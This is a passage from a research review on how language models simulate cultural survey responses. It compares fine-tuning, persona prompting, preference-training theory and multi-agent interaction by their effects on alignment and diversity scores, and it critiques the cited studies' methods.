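Zhang and colleagues also suggest that models lose finer differences between cultures because initial training leaves only a few independent directions in which the models' internal representations can vary. During fine-tuning, the strongest patterns in the survey data would take up those directions. The number of directions is roughly the representations' rank, and earlier research found that training neural networks tends to produce simple, low-rank solutions.

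To look for signs of this, they recorded the 100 most active neurons in each feed-forward layer for each question and combined the results across questions. In most cases, fewer than 10% of the original model's active neurons remained in the set after fine-tuning. The number of newly active neurons was usually less than half the original total, and only a quarter of it in Qwen 2.5. So the fine-tuned models used fewer neurons, and most of these were not in the original set.

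This fits the hypothesis but tests it only indirectly. The number of active neurons doesn't determine the rank, because a small set of neurons that vary independently can have a higher rank than a large set that vary together. Training on thousands of short survey answers might also change which neurons are active, regardless of what the answers are about. Fine-tuning the same models on multiple-choice questions unrelated to culture would show whether it does. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is not a rigorous causal validation.

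### Training on whole distributions

Cao and colleagues trained models to reproduce a country's full distribution of answers. Their method minimises the KL divergence between the human answer shares and the model's first-token probabilities, which avoids losing information through greedy decoding. Alignment rose in all seven models. The scores below are 1 − JSD, averaged over five test sets containing countries, questions or both that the models hadn't seen in training.

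| Model | Before | After | After, with the wrong country in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 0.749 | 0.808 | 0.789 |
| Vicuna 1.5 13B | 0.754 | 0.819 | 0.787 |
| Llama 3 8B Base | 0.765 | 0.812 | 0.787 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.613 | 0.823 | 0.786 |
| DeepSeek-Distilled-Qwen 7B | 0.648 | 0.801 | 0.786 |
| DeepSeek-Distilled-Qwen 14B | 0.721 | 0.826 | 0.795 |
| DeepSeek-Distilled-Qwen 32B | 0.701 | 0.822 | 0.796 |

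Llama 3 8B Instruct reached 0.88 or more on familiar questions in new countries, but only about 0.78 on new questions.

Much of the improvement was not specific to any country. Llama 3 8B Instruct gained 0.210, but its score with the wrong country in the prompt rose by almost as much, from 0.599 to 0.786. The model had mainly learned how people's answers are distributed in general. The base model gained only 0.047, and about half of that depended on naming the right country in the prompt.

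Cao and colleagues measured the diversity scores of the two Llama models on new questions. With training, the base model's score rose slightly and the Instruct model's fell, leaving both at similar levels below the human one. The Instruct model's fall doesn't seem to reflect a loss of real differences. On the same two test sets, naming the wrong country lowered its alignment score by about 0.012 before training and 0.026 afterwards, so its answers came to depend more on the right country even as they varied less overall. Some of its original diversity was probably error.

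Cao and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which restricts changes to a model's weights to a few directions, and the base model still became slightly more diverse. A low-rank update is therefore not enough to cause flattening. This result doesn't refute the low-rank hypothesis, because the rank of an update is not the same as the rank of a model's representations.

### Adding descriptions of cultures

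Survey answers alone may not be enough to teach a model how cultures differ. In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) added NormAd, a collection of everyday situations that illustrate social norms, and Wikipedia articles about each culture. They trained a separate LoRA adapter, a small add-on to the model, for each of ten cultural settings, such as Korean, Turkish and Arabic. They then tested how well every adapter identified the texts that people in each setting had labelled offensive.

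Their C-DIST score measures whether each adapter works best for its own culture:

C-DIST = (1/n) Σ Mᵢᵢ / maxⱼ Mⱼᵢ

Mⱼᵢ is the F1 score of the adapter for culture j on texts from culture i. If the Korean adapter scores 40 on Korean texts and the best adapter scores 50, the Korean texts contribute 40/50 = 0.8 to the average. The average is 1 when no other adapter scores higher on a culture's texts than that culture's own adapter.

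| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey (WVS) | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| WVS and Wikipedia | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| WVS and NormAd | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| WVS, Wikipedia and NormAd | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

Adding NormAd to the survey data raised C-DIST in all three models, but only Llama's increase was large. Llama's average F1 score on the task also rose from 29.6 to 40.9, while the other two models' scores changed by less than a point. Adding Wikipedia as well removed the benefit in every model.

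Despite its name, C-DIST (cultural distinctiveness) doesn't measure diversity. Ten identical adapters would have equal scores on every culture's texts, which would give a perfect C-DIST of 1. Qwen's high figures could therefore mean that its adapters are well matched to their cultures or that they barely differ. C-DIST also depends on judgements of offensive language, and an adapter could get better at these without giving more accurate survey answers.

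### Changing the prompt instead

*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* aims to make a model's answers more accurate and more varied without training it. The method takes real respondents' answers to the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map and turns them into short persona descriptions for the prompts. The descriptions are worded to prevent unwarranted conclusions, such as that someone who disapproves of homosexuality must be conservative about everything. The model then assigns a probability to each survey answer for each persona, and the average over a country's personas is the prediction for that country.

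In tests of 12 models on ten countries, value personas gave more accurate national averages than country prompts or demographic personas for most combinations of model and country. The improvements were largest for countries such as Ghana. The predicted answers within a country still varied too little, so a second step spreads them out.

Raising the temperature would do that too, but on an ordered scale it also tends to move the average towards the middle. The paper therefore adds a correction:

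qₖ ∝ pₖ^(1/T) × e^(βrₖ)

Here pₖ is the original probability of option k, rₖ is its number on the scale, T is the temperature, and β is chosen to keep the average unchanged. An invented four-option question shows the effect at T = 2.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original probabilities | 5% | 80% | 13% | 2% | 2.12 |
| Higher temperature only | 14% | 55% | 22% | 9% | 2.26 |
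| With the correction | 18% | 58% | 19% | 6% | 2.12 |

The researchers chose the temperature for each question using only the other questions. The resulting spread of answers was much closer to people's, and the averages were no less accurate. Lowering the temperature below its default increased errors with every prompting method. Greedy decoding may therefore reduce a study's accuracy as well as the diversity of answers.

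The paper measures diversity within cultures. Its correction does not change the differences between national averages, so any improvement in those has to come from the personas. The method also needs survey data from the country it simulates, and some of the test questions are close to the ones used to build the personas. For example, knowing what somebody thinks about homosexuality makes it easier to predict what they think about divorce.

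### General post-training

Most models go through extensive post-training before anyone fine-tunes them on survey answers. Ziaei followed Llama 3.1 70B through the stages that turned it into Tulu 3. Spread is again the standard deviation of the model's answers within a country divided by that of people's answers, so 1 is the human level. The Western countries are Australia, Germany, Great Britain, the Netherlands and the United States, and the other seven include Nigeria, China and Brazil.

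| Stage | Exact matches | Spread, Western countries | Spread, other countries | Earth mover's distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training only | 50.3% | 1.21 | 1.22 | 0.52 |
| After instruction tuning | 51.2% | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| After preference training | 49.7% | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 50.6% | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Preference-trained version, fine-tuned on survey answers | 57.9% | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.55 |

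Instruction tuning halved the overall spread and opened a gap between Western and other countries, while raising exact matches by less than one percentage point. The later stages of general post-training changed little. Survey fine-tuning made the answers more accurate but less varied, leaving simulated Nigerians with only 11% of the human spread. The original model's answers varied too much, but their distributions were the closest to people's. Some of the change during instruction tuning could come from the prompts, because the original model completed plain text and the others answered in a chat.

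The last model also lost differences between countries on at least one question. Asked whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, it answered "never" for all 1,544 simulated people in 11 countries. Real respondents averaged 2.23 in Nigeria and 3.44 in Kenya on the survey's scale from 1 ("never") to 10.

Post-training may reduce variety in matters other than values. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) compared five pairs of models with 7 billion parameters, where one model in each pair had gone through preference training and the other hadn't. In one task, simulated people named the colour they associated with a word such as "fame". Each answered twice, so that differences between people could be separated from one person's inconsistency. In the other task, the simulated people judged which of two animals or politicians was more similar to a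 third.

No model reached human diversity on the colour task. A few did on the similarity task, but none of those were preference-trained. Preference training generally went with less diversity, although the Gemma models were a partial exception. The average reduction on the colour task was about 0.5 points, compared with a human score of 15.8, so preference training explains little of the gap between models and people. The human data came mainly from the United States, and the study didn't compare cultures.

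A model with less varied answers can still simulate people well when they agree with each other. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 datasets of human answers and compared 13 base models, which had received only initial training, with their instruction-tuned versions. It grouped the questions by normalised entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when answers are split evenly among the options. Instruction tuning raised the simulation score by up to 40 points on the questions with the most agreement. The benefit shrank as disagreement grew, and above an entropy of about 0.8 instruction tuning made the simulations worse.

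The effect could therefore differ between countries on the same question. On the trust question, the entropy is 0.37 in Brazil, where nearly everyone chooses caution, and 0.94 in China. If the pattern holds for single questions, instruction tuning would make a model better at simulating Brazilian respondents on this question and worse at simulating Chinese ones.

Hu and colleagues estimate that instruction tuning directly improved the score by 6.46 points, probably because the models followed instructions better, and worsened it by 1.74 points by making their answers less spread out, for a net improvement. The results for base and tuned models are not fully comparable, since the researchers read the base models' first-token probabilities but asked the tuned models to state percentages. Base models may also do well on divided questions just because they are uncertain. A model with no relevant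 information that spreads its probability evenly will be nearly right whenever people are evenly split.

### Why preference training favours majorities

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, show mathematically how preference training can turn a modest majority into near-unanimity. Suppose a share p of raters prefers answer y to answer y′. Reinforcement learning from human feedback first fits a reward r to these preferences, using the formula

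p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(y′))))

The difference between the two rewards is therefore ln(p/(1 − p)). The second step trains the model to earn a high reward while staying close to a reference model, usually the version before preference training. A setting called β controls the penalty for moving away from it. The best possible model has the odds

π(y)/π(y′) = π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

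where π is the trained model's probability for an answer and π_ref is the reference model's. DPO has the same optimum. Typical values of β are between 0.01 and 0.1, so training raises the odds among raters to a power between 10 and 100. The table shows how often the best possible model gives the majority's answer if the reference model finds both answers equally likely.

| Raters who prefer the answer | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
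|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 52% | 69% | 99.97% |
| 64% | 64% | 99.7% | Over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | Over 99.9999% |

This explains a loss of variety within a group better than a loss of differences between cultures. If Chinese raters judged the answers a model gave as a Chinese person, and Brazilian raters judged those it gave as a Brazilian, the model would learn to answer the trust question with "trust" for nearly every Chinese person and "careful" for nearly every Brazilian. That would exaggerate the real difference between the two groups. The model's answers for different cultures would become more alike if one group of raters preferred the same answer whichever country the prompt named.

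The result also describes an optimum that real training may not reach. In Tulu 3, most of the drop in spread happened during instruction tuning, which doesn't use preferences between answers, and the preference stage then slightly increased the spread. Ziaei's survey fine-tuning with DPO fits the theory better, since it reduced the spread from 0.64 to 0.50.

Rewards based on a human distribution can also reduce the variety of a model's answers. Ziaei trained a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, with a reward equal to the share of people in a country who gave the same answer. The average reward is highest when the model always gives the most common answer, and the spread fell from 0.73 to 0.21. To reward a matching distribution, a training method would have to score many answers together.

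Slocum and colleagues propose changing the penalty instead. The usual penalty combines two terms, one that keeps the model close to the reference model and another that encourages varied answers. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives the second term its own setting, α. The best possible model then has the odds

π(y)/π(y′) = (π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′))^(β/α) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/α)

When α is 1 and the reference model gives the answers equal probability, an answer that 80% of raters prefer appears 80% of the time. In experiments with 7-billion-parameter Mistral models, the method produced more varied chat answers than DPO, with less loss of quality than raising the temperature causes. Quality still declined at high values of α, so Slocum and colleagues recommend a setting between standard training and full proportionality. Some disagreement among raters is noise, and a model that reproduced all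 the disagreement would also reproduce the raters' mistakes.

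## What mixing models and letting them interact does to the two scores

Researchers can also change both scores without training a model, by running the members of a simulated group on different models or by letting them see each other's answers. The two scores respond differently because alignment is an average over individual agents, while diversity is computed from the distances between agents. In a group of five, replacing the Brazilian agent changes one of the five scores behind the alignment average, but four of the ten distances behind the diversity score. Alignment rises if the new agent matches real Brazilians more closely than the old one did. The effect on diversity also depends on the other four agents, so the same replacement can raise it in one group and lower it in another.

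### Mixing models

Xu and colleagues scored every way of assigning their 18 models to the five countries in their main experiment. Of the 18⁵ assignments (about 1.89 million), only 18 use the same model for all five countries. Because the agents answer independently, every assignment combines answers from the same 90 sets, one for each model and country.

The best-aligned mixture scored 1.51 points higher on alignment than the best single model, and the most diverse mixture gained 1.65 points of diversity. Another mixture beat a comparable single model by 1.21 points on alignment and 3.18 on diversity. The most diverse mixture reached a diversity score of about 37.8, compared with 44.1 for people.

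The best mixture can't do worse than the best single model, because the search includes the single-model groups. For alignment, the best mixture uses whichever model matches each country best. Xu and colleagues chose and scored the mixtures on the same answers, so some of these models may have matched best only by chance. If all 18 models were equally well aligned with every country, and each score had an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best mixture would still appear to gain about 1.5 points. The real error is probably smaller, judging by the noise floors, but chance could account for a good part of the gain. Choosing a mixture on half of the questions and scoring it on the other half would give a fairer estimate.

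Another problem with the diversity gain is that two models can answer differently even when both play a Chinese respondent, so a mixture's score includes differences between models as well as between cultures. Having five different models play respondents from the same culture would measure this effect, but Xu and colleagues' noise-floor test used one model at a time.

*Preserving Disagreement* (Sela, 2026) provides some evidence that the effect is real. Seven agents with assigned priorities, such as security or efficiency, read a debate and ranked three policy options. Their first choices were more concentrated on one option when all the agents ran on Mistral 7B than when each ran on a different small model. Concentration, which is 100% when all seven agents make the same first choice, fell from 70.9% to 46.1% on child welfare and from 46.0% to 22.9% on housing. However, three of the agents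 shared the same priority, security, and still behaved considerably differently from one another on child welfare, so some of the added disagreement came from the models rather than the priorities. The study also tested only one single-model group, and agents all running on another model might have disagreed more than the Mistral agents did.

Sela then had Claude Sonnet 4 judge how faithfully each agent reasoned from its priority, and gave the more faithful agents more weight. Concentration fell further on child welfare, to 40.8%. On housing, where the most faithful agents tended to favour the same option, it rose to 26.6%, though the rise was not statistically significant. Giving faithful agents more weight can therefore increase or reduce a group's diversity, depending on whether those agents agree.

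### Choosing the cultures and the size of the group

Choosing different countries doesn't close the gap either, since even the most diverse of the 11,628 groups of five stayed well below the human score for the original five countries.

Xu and colleagues saw the gap between models and people widen as they added countries, and concluded that homogenisation is stronger in larger groups. For pairwise diversity, this can't be true of the average group. The agents answer independently, so adding one doesn't change the others' answers. Across all possible groups of a given size, every pair of countries appears equally often, so the average diversity is the same for groups of 2 as for groups of 19. This holds for both models and people, so the average gap between them is also the same at every size.

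The gap grew because the comparison used only the most diverse group of each size. With two agents, that is the most diverse of 171 pairs, and random errors help make some pairs look far apart. With 19 agents, only one group is possible, so there is nothing to select. The growing gap therefore doesn't show that larger groups make agents more alike.

### Showing agents each other's answers

In the experiments so far, the agents never interacted. Xu and colleagues next had each agent answer a question again after seeing the other four agents' previous answers, labelled by culture. Social identity theory suggests that contact with outsiders can strengthen people's identification with their own group. If the agents behaved this way, diversity would rise.

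Diversity fell in every system tested, by 1.27 points on average after one round of interaction. Alignment generally rose, but by much less. Over five rounds, Claude Opus 4.7 roughly kept the diversity it had after the first round, while many of the other systems lost more. None of the six systems returned to its original level of diversity. Alignment fluctuated within a narrow range and showed no steady trend.

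This is evidence that the scores are distinct under intervention, because the same change consistently lowered diversity but barely moved alignment. But the average loss is only about 4% of a typical model's diversity, and it could reflect less random answers rather than smaller cultural differences. Suppose a system scores 30 on diversity and 65 on alignment, with a noise floor of 10. If seeing other answers made the agents less random and halved the noise floor, diversity would fall to 28.7 and alignment would rise to 65.5, even if the differences between the agents' average answers stayed the same. That is close to the observed pattern. Repeating the test with five Chinese agents would show how much of the loss comes from reduced noise.

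The prompt also limits what the result can show about spontaneous conformity. It listed the answers, followed by the sentence "You may consider these answers before making your decision." A model could reasonably treat this as a hint that the answers were relevant, although a typical Nigerian view doesn't depend on what a Brazilian just said. Leaving out the sentence, or replacing the answers with random numbers, would help separate cultural influence from a tendency to follow whatever is in the prompt. It also isn't surprising that diversity didn't recover, since the agents were shown the others' answers again in every round. To test for lasting change, the agents would have to answer alone afterwards.

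Research on group identity in models partly supports the theory. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) asked 12 models questions that had a correct answer, and showed them seven other participants who all gave the same wrong answer. The models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time when the participants had no group label, 16.7% when they belonged to the model's own group, and 7.6% when they belonged to another group. Participants from another group therefore had less influence, but this measure can't show whether they pushed a model further away from their position, which the theory requires for diversity to rise. Most of these effects disappeared when the models reasoned before answering.

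### Separating interaction from instability

Agents may change their answers even when nobody disagrees with them. In *Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation* (Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney, 2024), groups of five GPT-3.5 agents with different nationalities answered questions about international relations privately, debated them, and then answered privately again. In groups that began split four to one, the lone dissenter changed its answer 53% of the time, and members of the majority changed theirs 46% of the time. In groups that began unanimous, 29% of agents gave a different answer afterwards. Much of the change was therefore probably due to instability rather than pressure from the majority.

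In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) measured this instability directly. They gave 25 agents, all running on the same small open model, opposing views on abortion, climate policy, immigration or elections. The agents discussed the topic for ten rounds in one of three networks, which determined whose replies they could read. In a solo condition, the same agents saw only their own earlier replies. A separate model rated each reply from strongly against to strongly for.

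| Condition | Other agents each one could read | Average loss of variance in opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Solo | 0 | 44% |
| Small-world network (mostly near neighbours, with a few long links) | 6 | 70% |
| Two loosely connected communities | 6 to 7 | 82% |
| Everyone connected | 24 | 86% |

The groups ended with less variety than the solo agents in 98 of 108 runs, so interaction reduced diversity. But a before-and-after comparison would have greatly overstated its effect, because the solo agents also lost variety. Nearly all of their loss happened in the second round. The prompt may be partly responsible, because only the first-round prompt included an instruction to match the strength of the wording to the assigned view.

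In 53 runs, every agent that still had an opinion ended on the same side. Opinions in the groups became more extreme on average instead of settling on a compromise, whereas solo agents became more moderate. Fadel and colleagues also tried three ways of preserving disagreement. The most effective one hid the agents' names and accepted a change of opinion only if the agent made the same change whichever order the arguments came in. All three preserved some variety, but mostly delayed the halving of variance by about one round.

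*Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) reports a similar contrast. About 94% to 99% of groups that initially disagreed were unanimous after twelve rounds of debate, compared with about 36% when the agents reflected instead.

These losses are much larger than the one in Xu and colleagues' experiment, even allowing for variance falling faster than distance. One likely reason is that their agents exchanged only numbers and received the same cultural instruction in every round, while the agents in the other studies exchanged arguments.

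Long conversations don't always change agents much, though. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) based about 1,200 personas on World Values Survey respondents and gave each a position on the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map. The personas talked in pairs about topics such as retirement and automation, with about six conversations each. A model then judged which values they had expressed.

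| Model | Expressed the assigned values in the first two conversations | Drifted over all conversations | Balanced on both axes at the end (19.8% assigned) | Traditional and survival-oriented at the end (10.3% assigned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 1.9% | 13.0% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 3.9% | 7.7% | 37.2% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 32.1% | 6.4% | 6.6% | 39.2% |

Most personas failed to express their assigned values from the start, and few changed later. The population ended up with far fewer moderates than the survey data. But the study probably understates the effect of interaction, because its starting point includes two conversations and its later measure covers the whole history, including those two. Any influence during the first two conversations therefore counts as an initial failure.

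In a smaller test with 82 personas, removing demographic details and leaving only the assigned values raised GPT-4o's initial success rate to 71%. A detailed persona may therefore make it harder for a model to express its assigned values.

Interaction can also make models more accurate about different cultures. *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025) found that debate between models raised average accuracy and brought accuracy for other cultural groups to about 97% of that for English-speaking countries. Agreement could help there because the agents were looking for one right answer to each question. In a multicultural survey group, agreement between agents is often an error, since each agent is compared with a different group of people.

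### From survey answers to group decisions

To test whether diversity affects a group's decisions, Xu and colleagues used participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend public money. They created 13 projects from the survey's topics, including a religious heritage festival, a network of safety cameras and support for immigrants. Five agents each chose four projects, and the researchers repeated the vote 20 times, for 400 votes per group. They compared the most and least diverse groups of five countries for Claude Opus 4.7.

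The more diverse group spread its votes much more widely than the less diverse group, which concentrated on a few projects. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite showed the same pattern. But Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the result can't isolate the effect of diversity, because the groups represented different countries. People from the countries in the less diverse group might also have agreed on what to fund. The result is even less surprising because the projects came from the survey topics the researchers used to measure diversity. A wider spread of votes also doesn't necessarily change what gets built, since both groups fund four projects if the four most popular win.

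A better test would keep the countries the same and vary the models. The 1.89 million mixtures probably include groups with similar alignment but different diversity, and researchers could compare these groups' votes with real people's. *LLM Voting* (2024) compared models with people using data from a participatory budgeting experiment and found that the models' choices lacked diversity. No temperature setting kept the choices both diverse and humanlike, so more diverse votes alone aren't evidence of a better simulation.

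Huang, Zhao and colleagues had earlier studied diversity as a possible benefit to a group in *On the Dynamics of Multi-Agent LLM Communities Driven by Value Diversity* (2025), without comparing it with human survey answers. They created communities of 4, 10 or 30 agents, all running on Llama 3.1 70B. In some communities the agents had a mix of values from Schwartz's theory, in some they had similar values, and in others they had no assigned values. The agents chatted freely for 25 rounds, and then each proposed two rules for the community.

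When agents had no assigned values, nearly 90% of the rules were what the researchers call Rousseauian, emphasising consensus and the common good. When agents had assigned values, 80.3% were Rousseauian and 15.7% were Lockean, emphasising individual rights and fair procedure. This comparison shows the effect of assigning values, not of mixing different values. Huang and colleagues also report that balanced communities had deeper conversations and better rules than uniform ones. They say in their abstract that diversity made values more stable and that extreme diversity caused instability, but they give no figures for either claim, and in their results they describe benefits that kept rising up to the fully balanced groups.

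The researchers in this study assigned diversity to the agents, whereas Xu and colleagues measured it from the agents' answers. The difference matters because agents with different instructions can still answer alike, as the personas in Atif and colleagues' study often did. Mixed and uniform communities also differ in which values they contain, as well as how varied those values are. *Human Values Matter* (2026) varied how many agents in a community held a given value and found that some values made communities more stable, while others, including tradition, made them less stable. An advantage for a mixed community could therefore come from one helpful value that the uniform community lacked.
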